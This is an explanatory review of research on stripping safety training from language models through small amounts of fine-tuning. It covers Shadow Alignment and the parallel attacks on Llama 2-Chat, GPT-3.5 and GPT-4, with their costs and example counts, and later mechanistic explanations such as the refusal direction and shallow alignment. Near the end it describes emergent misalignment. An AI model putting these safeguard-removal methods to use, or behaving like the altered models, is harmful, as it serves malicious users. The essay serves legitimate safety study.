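The categories were a poor fit as well. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Malicious code fits none of these categories, and neither does advice on committing a crime unless it is also violent or abusive, so a calm, competent guide to fraud could score close to zero. OpenAI announced two categories for advice on wrongdoing in *Upgrading the Moderation API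 with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), a year after Yang's team took its measurements. The same update brought the scores closer to true probabilities, so a score of 0.015 from the 2023 version should not be read as a 1.5% probability.

This explains the scores for answers about malware and illegal activity, but the test also included hate speech, which the classifier did have a category for. If hate speech made up about a third of the 200 questions and everything else scored zero, the hate speech answers would have averaged only about 0.05. So the classifier gave low scores even to answers it was built to catch. The one printed hate speech sample may indicate why. Asked to disparage a group of people, the altered model writes in a detached tone about how others might see them. The reply is objectionable, but it contains no insults or threats. Bianchi and colleagues had chosen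 OpenAI's tool as the best of many they tried, but still called it an approximate estimate. The human ratings probably overstate what the answers could be used for, and the automatic scores certainly understate how unsafe the model had become.

### Whether the answers were correct

Neither method checked whether the answers were right. A model can stop refusing and then give instructions that would fail, and grading the instructions takes expertise in the subject. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around this problem. They made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. This let them separate how often a jailbreak got any answer from how often the answer was correct. They defined the jailbreak tax as

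(B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions that the original model gets right, before anyone teaches it to refuse them, and J is the share it gets right after the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. If a model solved 80% of the problems originally and 60% of those it answered after a jailbreak, the tax would be 25%.

The tax varied enormously among methods that defeated refusals about equally well. Giving the model many example dialogues barely reduced accuracy, while methods that reworded the request could reduce it by up to 92% of its original level. The calculation needs the baseline B, which comes from a version of the model that never learned to refuse, to show whether the jailbreak caused a bad answer or the model would have given one anyway. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, also tested jailbreaks on models without safety training.

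Shadow Alignment does not reword requests, so there is no reason to expect losses near 92%. As a rough comparison, the altered 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat fell from 43.1% to 40.6% on ordinary school mathematics, a loss of about 6% of its original score. This suggests that the model lost little accuracy, but only on questions it was always willing to answer. On forbidden questions, it may have picked up vagueness as well as willingness to answer from the 100 answers by a weaker model that it was trained to imitate. Like Nikolić's team, Yang and colleagues measured the share of questions that get an answer, but they have no equivalent measure of how accurate the answers to forbidden questions are.

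Even a correct answer is not necessarily dangerous. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether someone could have found the same information elsewhere, such as through an internet search. The altered models had 7 or 13 billion weights and modest scores on the knowledge and mathematics tests, and most of the information a criminal could have got from them in 2023 was probably easy to find.

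### Two comparisons the team did not make

The experiments compare each model with itself before the attack, which shows that the training changed the models but not which part of the training was responsible. Training the same models on 100 harmless questions and answers, with the same number of passes and the same older model writing the answers, could have tested this. If the violation rate had still risen, fine-tuning itself would have caused part of the effect; otherwise, the harmful content would have been responsible. A rise was a real possibility, since Qi and colleagues found in the same month that harmless data could also weaken refusals. The comparison would have been especially useful here because much of the training set was so mild. The experiment on variety cannot replace it, because every version of the training set consisted of forbidden questions.

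The other missing comparison is with a model that had never had safety training, which would help in interpreting the results on toxic language. The team gave five of the models 964 prompts from ToxiGen, a test designed to draw out hateful statements about groups of people, and used a classifier to judge the output. All five became more toxic after the attack, and the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat became 30 times more toxic. How much toxic output that means depends heavily on the starting point, which may have been very low. Meta's largest chat model had scored 0.01% on a test of this kind. If the 13-billion-weight model started at 0.1%, for example, it would have risen to 3%.

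Models without safety training produce far more than that. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the pretrained LLaMA with 13 billion weights gave toxic output for 82.6% of the ToxiGen prompts. After tuning on five different sets of ordinary instruction data, the share ranged from 5.2% to 78.9%. These figures are for Llama 2's predecessor, and Meta's figure for its largest Llama 2 before tuning was only 24.6%, so results from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Even so, the altered Llama 2-Chat may have remained much less toxic than the base model Meta published alongside it. The attack could have removed the model's refusals while leaving much of the rest of its tuning in place.

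Bianchi and colleagues found that open models tuned only on general instructions, with no harmful examples, sometimes answered unsafe requests in detail. Testing such a model on the same 200 questions, and grading its answers in the same way, would have helped to show how much Shadow Alignment adds to what an attacker could already do.

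## What other teams found in the same months, and the case for publishing

On 5 October 2023, one day after the Shadow Alignment paper appeared, seven researchers at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford submitted a paper with much the same finding. By the end of November, two more groups had removed refusals from larger models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and GPT-4. The GPT-4 group cited the two October papers as concurrent work, while the others seem to have worked without knowing of one another. The four teams used different training data, test questions and scoring methods, so a quirk in any one experiment cannot explain the result.

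### Ten examples, and harmless ones

Qi and colleagues attacked two models: the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat, which Yang's team had also used, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They drew their harmful examples from a collection published by Anthropic, turned each into a single question and answer, and checked by hand that all were harmful. To test the models, they compiled 330 other questions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

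| Training data | Llama 2-Chat, 7 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 50 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.3% | 1.8% → 87.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none openly harmful | 0% → 68.2% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
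| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless, with images) | 0% → 18.8% | not tested |

The starting rates differ because the team used a different system prompt with each kind of data. For each kind, it used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt alone cannot explain the increases.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on ten examples, a fifth of the smallest set that Yang's team had tried. After five updates to the weights, the model gave fully harmful replies to half of their questions. Going from 50 examples to 100 changed the result by only one question. Ten examples also overcame GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training almost completely, for less than $0.20, and as far as the researchers could tell, none of their attacks set off OpenAI's checks on training data. A stricter filter might have caught the openly harmful examples, but it would have had more trouble with a separate set of ten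 that the team wrote to make the models more obedient, because those contained no harmful text.

The last three rows of the table give the comparison with harmless data that the Shadow Alignment experiments lacked. Alpaca is a widely used set of about 52,000 machine-written instructions and answers for training models to be more useful. Training Llama 2-Chat on it for one pass, at Meta's recommended settings, raised the number of fully harmful replies from 1 to 53 out of 330. So fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to.

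But the harmful examples did far more damage with far less training. The attack used 100 harmful examples and took 50 updates. One pass through the harmless Alpaca data used more than 500 times as many examples and took roughly 400 updates, yet it led to only a fifth of the harmfulness rate. For this model, at least, most of the effect came from the content of the examples.

Alpaca is not a perfectly matched control, because the harmful run changed the weights in larger steps. When Qi's team also used larger steps on Alpaca, or smaller batches, refusals generally weakened further. A clean comparison would use 100 harmless examples and the same settings as the harmful run.

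In both models, harmless training consistently weakened refusals most on questions about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Malware was also one of Yang's held-out areas, so some of the compliance Yang found there may have come from fine-tuning of any kind.

The 16.1% figure also can't be applied to the other seven models in the Shadow Alignment study. In December 2023, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reported that fine-tuning on harmless data raised GPT-4's average harm score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5, although OpenAI's filter blocked the openly harmful datasets. In Qi's test, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged only 2.47 after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The damage from harmless data evidently varies a great deal with the model, the data and the test.

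### Why 98.5% and 80% do not conflict

Yang's team and Qi's team both trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Yang's team reported a violation rate of 98.5%, and Qi's team reported a harmfulness rate of 80.0%. The two rates measure different things, so they can't show that Shadow Alignment was the stronger attack.

A violation is any answer that is not a refusal, while the harmfulness rate counts only replies with the highest harm score, 5. Qi's team also published the average score, 4.54, which can be used to estimate how many harmful replies the stricter measure leaves out. Over 330 replies, that average gives a total of about 1,498 points. The 264 replies that scored 5 account for 1,320 of them, leaving about 178 points for the other 66. Since none of those 66 scored more than 4, at least 37 must have scored above 1. GPT-4 therefore judged at least 301 of the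 330 replies, or 91%, to be harmful to some degree. A score above 1 is not quite the same as an answer, but much of the gap could come from the difference in scoring.

The questions also differed. Yang's 200 questions came from GPT-4 and covered three plainly objectionable areas. Qi's 330 covered 11 kinds of prohibited use, including political campaigning, where even a complete answer might not score a 5.

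Yang's team made five times as many passes through its training examples as Qi's team. But at the settings stated in the two papers, Yang's attack updated the weights only 25 times, while Qi's updated them 50 times, in larger steps. The two sets of examples came from different sources, and no one has reported running both through the same procedure.

Even a shared scoring method does not guarantee comparable numbers. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* followed Qi's method with a different set of questions and reports an average harm score of 4.33 for GPT-3.5 before the attack, while Qi's team measured 1.13. Readers can still compare the direction and rough size of the change within each experiment. On this model, both teams got harmful replies to none or almost none of the questions before the attack and to most of them afterward.

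### The same result on larger models

Yang's team had left the largest Llama 2-Chat model for later because they lacked the hardware. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported results for that model before the end of the month, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They used LoRA, a memory-saving form of fine-tuning, and stored each original weight in one byte, so the 70 billion weights took up about 70 gigabytes, little enough for one high-end GPU. The project cost less than $200, including the rented GPU and the machine-written training data.

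On the team's own set of 783 harmful requests, the unaltered 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 and the altered one refused 5. The altered model scored about one percentage point higher on each of two standard tests of general ability. It also refused only 5 of 520 requests in a second, public set. The researchers counted refusals in the public set by searching for stock phrases, which would miss refusals worded unusually. For their own set, they also had a person read every reply.

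They added 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from the training data. The model refused 17 of the 886 requests (1.9%), so 12 of those refusals must have concerned copyright. That is nearly 12% of the copyright requests, compared with less than 1% of the requests on subjects covered in training. The attack worked on a subject left out of training, as it had in Yang's experiments, though less completely.

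Lermen and colleagues also compared the attack with a simple jailbreak that any user could type. The jailbreak cut the refusal rate of the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models to between 35% and 55%. After fine-tuning, the same jailbreak left no refusals in the 7- and 70-billion-weight models. Changing the weights may therefore add little for some requests, but this jailbreak alone still failed on a large share of them.

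GPT-4 was in principle harder to attack, because it was the most capable model of the time and OpenAI kept its weights private. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) report that fine-tuning it on 340 examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 6.8% to 94.9%, at an estimated cost of under $245. The fine-tuned model nearly matched or slightly beat the original on five standard tests. The harm test had only 59 questions, so the number of harmful answers rose from 4 to 56.

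As in Shadow Alignment, a weaker model had written the training answers. Training on them did not noticeably reduce GPT-4's general usefulness, which supports the idea that such answers teach a model to comply more than they teach it what to say. The altered GPT-4 answered ten of 16 more difficult requests and still refused the other six at first, but the researchers eventually got answers to those too.

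### What Shadow Alignment added

The October paper from Qi's team attracted more notice. Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, a newsletter commentary from autumn 2023, suggested this might be because Yang's team had at first shown no results on OpenAI's service and had not released a benchmark. At ICLR in 2024, Qi's team had a talk at the main conference, while Yang's team had a poster at a workshop where Lermen and Rogers-Smith gave a talk on their attack.

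Yet the Shadow Alignment paper gives better evidence on several points. Yang's team tested eight open-weight models from five organisations, so the weakness cannot be peculiar to Meta's way of training. Qi's team tested only one. Yang's team also kept three whole subject areas out of its training data. Qi's team kept its training and test questions separate but did not hold out entire subjects, so its results give less evidence of how far the change spreads. Yang's team also tested general ability more widely than the other teams did.

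The Shadow Alignment experiments included tests in Chinese and French and over several turns of conversation, while Qi's main experiments and those of Lermen's team did not. These tests matter to anyone designing a defence because they showed that the attack altered something the model uses across languages and throughout a conversation. If the damage had been limited to single exchanges in English, a developer might have hoped to contain it by strengthening the model elsewhere.

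### Whether to publish

All four teams had to decide how much to disclose. Yang and colleagues acknowledged in their ethics statement that spreading the method carried a notable risk of misuse. They argued that open discussion mattered more, because it would prompt others to work on prevention and because malicious people could otherwise use the technique without anyone watching for it. They also published their training settings and the prompt they used to have GPT-4 write the questions.

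The other teams held more back. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing and kept their test questions and the models' replies private, partly because some replies contained what might be working links to malicious websites. They planned to release their code without the harmful data, and reported extra results on a public set of questions so that others could check the finding. Zhan and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI and worked with the company, which then began to filter some harmful inputs, though the team's training examples still got through. Lermen and colleagues did not release the altered model, the dataset or the exact method.

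Some readers thought even that was too much. Lermen's group described its work in two posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The posts were an early account of the attack on the 70-billion-weight model and *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023). One commenter wrote that they had found the same weakness in their own projects but had chosen to say nothing, because they had no solution and thought it inappropriate to draw attention to a safety problem without one. They voted against both posts for explaining the mechanics at length. Another forum user described a team that planned to take similar results privately to politicians and ask for legislation.

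Gade replied that the second post revealed as little as possible, essentially that the safeguards could be removed and how much this cost. Including the price strengthened the argument while revealing little about the method. Another reply was that somebody had to demonstrate publicly that current safety training did not withstand LoRA, whether or not a remedy existed. A sceptic saw little danger in any of this, since recipes for drugs and explosives were easier to find with a search engine.

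The objection follows a sensible custom in computer security, where researchers tell a manufacturer about a flaw and give it time to issue a fix before they tell the public. This worked, up to a point, with OpenAI, which could change its service for every customer at once. It could not work the same way for Llama 2, because waiting would not have protected the copies people had already downloaded. A rule against publishing problems without solutions would also have delayed publication for a long time. In January 2024, Henderson, Qi and colleagues wrote in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* that no available measure could guarantee to prevent harmful customisation of either open or hosted models.

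Secrecy would have achieved little. At least three groups found the weakness within a month, commenters on the forum had also come across it, and the technique was ordinary fine-tuning with different data. People were already sharing versions of Llama 2 that would answer almost anything, most of them built on the base model. But developers and governments had a decision to make, and they needed to know about the weakness to make it. As Lermen's team pointed out, the Llama 2 paper does not discuss attackers who fine-tune the model.

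Gade mentioned that removing a model's refusals can also help evaluators find out what it is capable of. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may or may not know how, and an ordinary test cannot show which. The model's underlying capability is what matters if an attacker is going to remove the refusals anyway.

All this supports publishing the finding and its cost. It is a weaker argument for publishing every detail, which Yang's ethics statement doesn't address separately. Qi's and Lermen's teams made a convincing case without publishing the harmful data. Still, Yang's extra details probably helped attackers very little, because anyone could already get the hard part, a capable model with public weights.

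The teams disagreed about open release. Gade and colleagues presented their demonstration as a reason not to publish model weights. Interconnects inferred from the ease of the attack that safety training in open models protects companies from liability but does little against malicious users, and still concluded that developers should release the weights. Yang's team also supported open release, but wanted the models to be harder to misuse.

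### The three recommendations

Yang and colleagues ended their paper with three proposals, each about a sentence long. They did not test any of them, but other researchers later took up all three.

The first was to filter harmful text out of the data when building a model. Fine-tuning on 100 examples can remove a model's refusals but can hardly teach it a whole field, so an attacker could extract less from a model that never learned the dangerous material. Meta did the opposite when it chose to keep toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data. Lermen and colleagues saw another difficulty, which is that some knowledge has both good and bad uses. Understanding software helps people repair security flaws but also exploit them, and a developer cannot filter out the knowledge for one without losing the other. Filtering also doesn't stop an attacker from adding the missing material later, although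 that would take much more data than undoing refusals.

The second proposal was to develop safeguards that are harder to remove, for instance through adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks during training. Developers use hostile prompts for this when defending against jailbreaks. To defend against fine-tuning, they would have to imitate the attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the original weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests afterward. The attacker can then use other data, larger steps or more passes. A safeguard that withstands five updates would have stopped Qi's smallest attack on Llama 2-Chat but might fail against a slightly longer one. Lermen's team suggested the more modest goal of guaranteeing that a model resists LoRA with added matrices up to a stated size.

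The third was a self-destructing model, which would lose its abilities if anyone trained it towards harmful behaviour, so an attacker who removed its refusals would be left with a useless model. Researchers had shown a version of this on a small language model, but Lermen and colleagues doubted that it would work on general models such as Llama 2, partly because of the computing it required. Harmful training would also have to trigger the loss of abilities without ordinary training doing so, since most people who download open weights want to adapt them. Qi's results with Alpaca suggest that this is difficult, because harmless training also changed Llama 2-Chat's weights in a way that weakened its refusals. An attacker who ruined one copy could also start again from the original download.

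## Why so few examples are enough: explanations from 2024 to 2026

The 2023 papers measured how the altered models behaved but explained little about what had changed inside them. Developers who want refusals to survive fine-tuning need to know this. If the training damages an identifiable part of a model, they can try to protect that part, but this would be useless if the training can work around it. From 2024, researchers compared the probabilities, weights and internal activity of models before and after tampering, and arrived at several explanations that overlap and sometimes conflict.

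### Abilities the models already had

Yang and colleagues drew on LIMA's idea that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and alignment triggers its use. On this view, the 100 examples taught the models almost nothing about crime and changed only which requests they would answer.

Most of what the altered models wrote about held-out subjects such as malware must have come from earlier training, because the attack's training set was so small. Answers in the ten training areas averaged about 170 words, so 100 of them come to roughly 17,000 words, while Llama 2 had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. The altered models' scores on factual knowledge also barely changed.

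Yang's team used machine-written answers partly because of cost and partly because they expected such predictable text to disturb a model's other abilities less. A model already gives a high probability to most of the words in a predictable answer, so training has little to correct except the decision to answer at all.

Later work on activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, supports this separation between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, credits Zhao and colleagues with finding one internal signal for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the harmfulness signal grows clearer as a harmful reply continues, although it is easy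 to detect only at certain tokens. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that different types of harmful reply share one mechanism. If so, training on fraud could easily affect answers about malware.

The examples may not need to be harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that, under certain conditions, models that learned to answer harmless questions they had tended to refuse also became more willing to answer harmful ones. This may help explain why Yang's training set worked despite its many mild questions about law, money and health.

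All this explains why an attacker doesn't have to supply knowledge, but not why the models stopped refusing so quickly. A model could in principle contain the knowledge and still be very hard to train out of refusing.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Xiangyu Qi, who led one of the October 2023 studies, worked with a new team on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025). They argue that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins, and they call this shallow safety alignment.

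On 330 harmful questions, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Researchers then made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its replies with similar words. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who open with a refusal seldom go on to help. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

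To find out whether it had done so, the team compared the chat model with the base model one token at a time. They gave both models a harmful question and the beginning of a harmful answer, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. The measure, called KL divergence, is

D = Σ P(w) ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

where P(w) is the chat model's probability for token w, Q(w) is the base model's, and the sum runs over every possible token. It is zero when the two models agree completely. In both the Llama 2 and Gemma families, the divergence was large for the first few tokens of the answer and much smaller after that.

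An example with invented probabilities shows what this means. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, by complying or by refusing. The chat model gives these openings probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, and the base model gives them 0.60 and 0.40. The divergence at the first token is

0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.40) + 0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.60) ≈ 0.86

Suppose that, further into a compliant answer, the chat model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, while the base model gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence at that point is only about 0.006. The two models differ greatly in whether they start to comply, but they continue a compliant answer in almost the same way.

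Suppose the chat model begins to comply with a harmful request with probability 0.01 and, once it has begun, finishes the harmful answer 80% of the time. Its overall chance of giving a harmful answer is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8%. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a compliant opening to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

Fine-tuning also pushes hardest on the opening. The model scores every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gives a token in a training example probability p, the loss pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. In the invented example, the strength is 0.99 for the compliant opening and 0.30 for a later token with a probability of 0.70.

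Qi and colleagues measured the same pattern in a real attack that trained Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The loss, the gradients and the resulting change in predictions were all greatest at the first few tokens. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Yang's attack made at least 25 updates, each smaller, to a model of this size.

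The team also suggested why safety training ends up shallow. People who write example replies do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the model is never trained on that pattern. In reinforcement learning, the model soon opens almost every reply to a harmful question with a refusal, so the reward model has few bad continuations to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Under its assumptions, the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens across updates.

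Deeper safety training should have solved the problem if shallowness were its only cause. The researchers trained Llama 2-Chat further on 256 harmful questions. Half the time, the training text placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. When forced to begin a reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model went on to give a harmful reply 42.1% of the time, and the retrained model 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. Scores on general tests changed little.

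But the retrained model remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, perhaps because the attacker's examples contain complete answers. In the invented example, suppose deeper training cuts the chance of finishing a harmful answer from 80% to 5%. An attacker who changes only the opening then succeeds 4.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.05). But fine-tuning on complete answers also raises the probability of every later token that the model has learned to avoid, and the effect is strong because those tokens now have low probabilities.

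Depth does matter, since the team kept most refusals intact by holding the first few tokens close to their original probabilities during training. Shallow training is also avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in a staged order suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. Still, the opening of a reply does not fully determine the rest. The base Llama 2 produced a harmful reply about one time in six even when the reply was made to start with "I cannot", and some of the models in Yang's tests called a request illegal before helping with it.

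### A small part of the network

Other researchers looked for where in a model refusal happens. As a model processes each token, it carries forward a long list of activations that every layer reads and adds to. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, which can be present to varying degrees. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction that largely controlled whether it refused.

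Suppressing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers could also make the models answer harmful requests with a simple, permanent change to the weights, which needed no training and no examples of harmful answers. This helps explain Shadow Alignment, because training on 100 examples needs to change little in the model if refusal depends on something so simple.

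The change to the weights worked less consistently on Llama 2-Chat, the main model family in the 2023 attacks. With Meta's standard system prompt in place, the altered 7-billion-weight version gave harmful answers to only 22.6% of a standard set of requests, compared with 79.9% without it. For the 70-billion-weight version, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. Qwen, a Chinese model family, showed no such gap. The system prompt offers little protection, because anyone who downloads a model can leave it out, but the gap does mean that Llama 2 had some way of refusing that survived the change.

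In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the two smaller Llama 2-Chat models for weights that mattered for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. These made up about 3% of the total, and disabling them made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests. They also searched for patterns of change in the weight matrices, like those that LoRA learns, and found that about 2.5% of the possible patterns were critical to safety.

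The 7-billion-weight model averaged 58% on six general tests before the weights were disabled. The researchers claim only that its average stayed above 50% afterward, though they describe the models' usefulness as largely unaffected. Yang's fine-tuning attack lowered no model's score by more than a point on a different set of six tests. Fine-tuning seems to remove refusals with less damage than disabling the weights, which suggests that the two methods work differently.

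Wei's team tested this by freezing the weights most important for safety, so that training could not change them, and then fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model on a few harmless examples from Alpaca. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests the model then failed to refuse.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
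| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

The starting figures are surprisingly high, since in 2023 a full pass through Alpaca had led the same model to give fully harmful replies to only 16.1% of questions. Wei's team used a much looser standard, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the training settings may also have differed. The comparison within the table is still sound, and it shows that freezing nearly half the model made no difference with 50 or more examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. A developer who finds the weights that produce refusals therefore still does not know which weights an attacker will have to change.

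Later studies also complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and similar replies, including refusals of hate speech and replies to questions too incomplete to answer. Each had its own direction, and most pairs of directions were only moderately similar. Yet strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests of all kinds, even harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Suppressing the direction for safety refusals had a narrower effect. Safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

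*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger challenge. The researchers tested five Llama and Qwen models for any set of directions that handled safety alone. They identified the directions in which safety training had moved the weights most. When further training moved the weights along those directions instead of random ones, mathematics problems improved a model's mathematics more, and harmful answers made it more harmful. They then trained on a mixture that was one-fifth harmful and removed the part of the weight change that lay along those directions. This reduced harmfulness and mathematical skill together.

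This conflicts with Wei's results less than it might seem. Wei's team arrived at their 3% only after excluding weights that also served ordinary tasks. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores without this exclusion, general accuracy fell from 58% to about 35%. Disabling refusal in a finished model takes only a small change, but training moves the weights along directions that the model uses for everything it learns. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds that training can drift into directions that matter for safety even when its first updates avoid them, which could help explain why harmless data also weakens refusals.

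### A pull back towards pretraining

A further possibility is that safety training never settles in properly because pretraining outweighs it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end, one stiff and one weak. Pretraining, with its enormous amount of data, is the stiff spring, and alignment is the weak one. When something pulls on both, the weak spring stretches far more. In their formula, the disturbance F satisfies

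F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the size of a dataset and ΔKLᵢ is how far the model moves away from the behaviour that dataset taught it. If one dataset is 1,000 times the size of another, the same disturbance moves the model 1,000 times as far from the smaller one. A little fine-tuning should then undo alignment while leaving general knowledge almost untouched, as Yang's team found.

In one of two tests of the idea, the researchers tuned Llama models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then compared how easily later copies learned to imitate earlier ones with how easily earlier copies learned to imitate later ones. Imitating an earlier copy produced a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss is only indirect evidence of a pull back toward the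 earlier model.

The other experiment is more convincing. The team trained two small base models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in versions of one model with more pretraining. If this holds generally, a developer can't protect a model simply by adding more safety data of the same kind. Yang's results can't be used to test this, because nearly all the altered models ended up equally compliant.

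The theorem behind the spring analogy is limited because it describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train in stages, and an attacker's examples come last. It also relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which Ji and colleagues list as their main theoretical limitation. They add that they had not tested the effect across a model's whole course of training.

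The attacked models also do not simply return to the base model's behaviour. On the same 330 questions, Qi's later team measured 68.6% harmful replies from the base Llama 2 and 87.9% from the chat model after six updates of harmful training. The chat model's rate was probably higher because it was still better at following instructions. Yang's altered models could likewise still hold a conversation and answer everyday requests well. A general tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour cannot by itself explain why these models lost their safety training but kept the rest of their later training.

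### Where the explanations part ways

In the 2023 experiments with Alpaca, 100 harmful examples did far more damage than a whole dataset of harmless ones. The content of the examples would matter little if any kind of fine-tuning let a model revert to its behavior before safety training. The training settings were not identical, but the difference in damage was big enough to suggest that harmful examples act on refusal specifically.

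In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) identified a small group of directions linked to refusal inside an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, then tracked them as the model trained on ten harmful examples. During training, harmful questions activated those directions less and less, and the directions themselves shifted. Both changes kept pace with the rise in harmful answers. Asif and Amiri conclude that ordinary forgetting is not an adequate explanation. However, the experiment can't rule out that a broader change in the model caused both the changes in these directions and the harmful answers.

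The evidence is less settled on whether a model still recognises harm after an attack. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model can retain safety-related information while giving harmful answers, as one would expect if the attack only switched off refusal. But *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* gives examples of further damage in a Qwen model after researchers had removed many of the weights involved in refusal. Asked why a request to encourage suicide was harmful, the model's answer cited a typing error and unclear definitions. This method was far more aggressive than fine-tuning on 100 examples, so Yang's models may have kept this kind of judgement, but nobody tested them for it.

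*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists early tokens, sparse regions and the pull of pretraining as partial explanations of the same weakness. That seems right, but some of the explanations are better supported than others. The best-supported claim is that the models already had the abilities and the attack mainly removed refusals. There is also good evidence that much of the change happens at the start of the reply. Refusal depends on a small part of the finished network, but the freezing experiment shows that an attack can succeed without altering that part. The pull towards pretraining is the least certain explanation, but it is the only one that explains why more safety training might make the later loss of safety sharper.

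### When narrow training changes more than refusals

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect that is easily confused with Shadow Alignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a quick way to make money and called for the end of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026.

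A model that has lost its refusals does what a malicious user asks, whereas one with emergent misalignment may give harmful advice to someone who asked an innocent question. The two can occur separately. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model can become misaligned in open-ended conversation and still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the difference across eight open models and 13 training sets. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on questions outside the subject of the training. Because some behaviours were already common, they expressed each increase as a share of the room left for it to grow:

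(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

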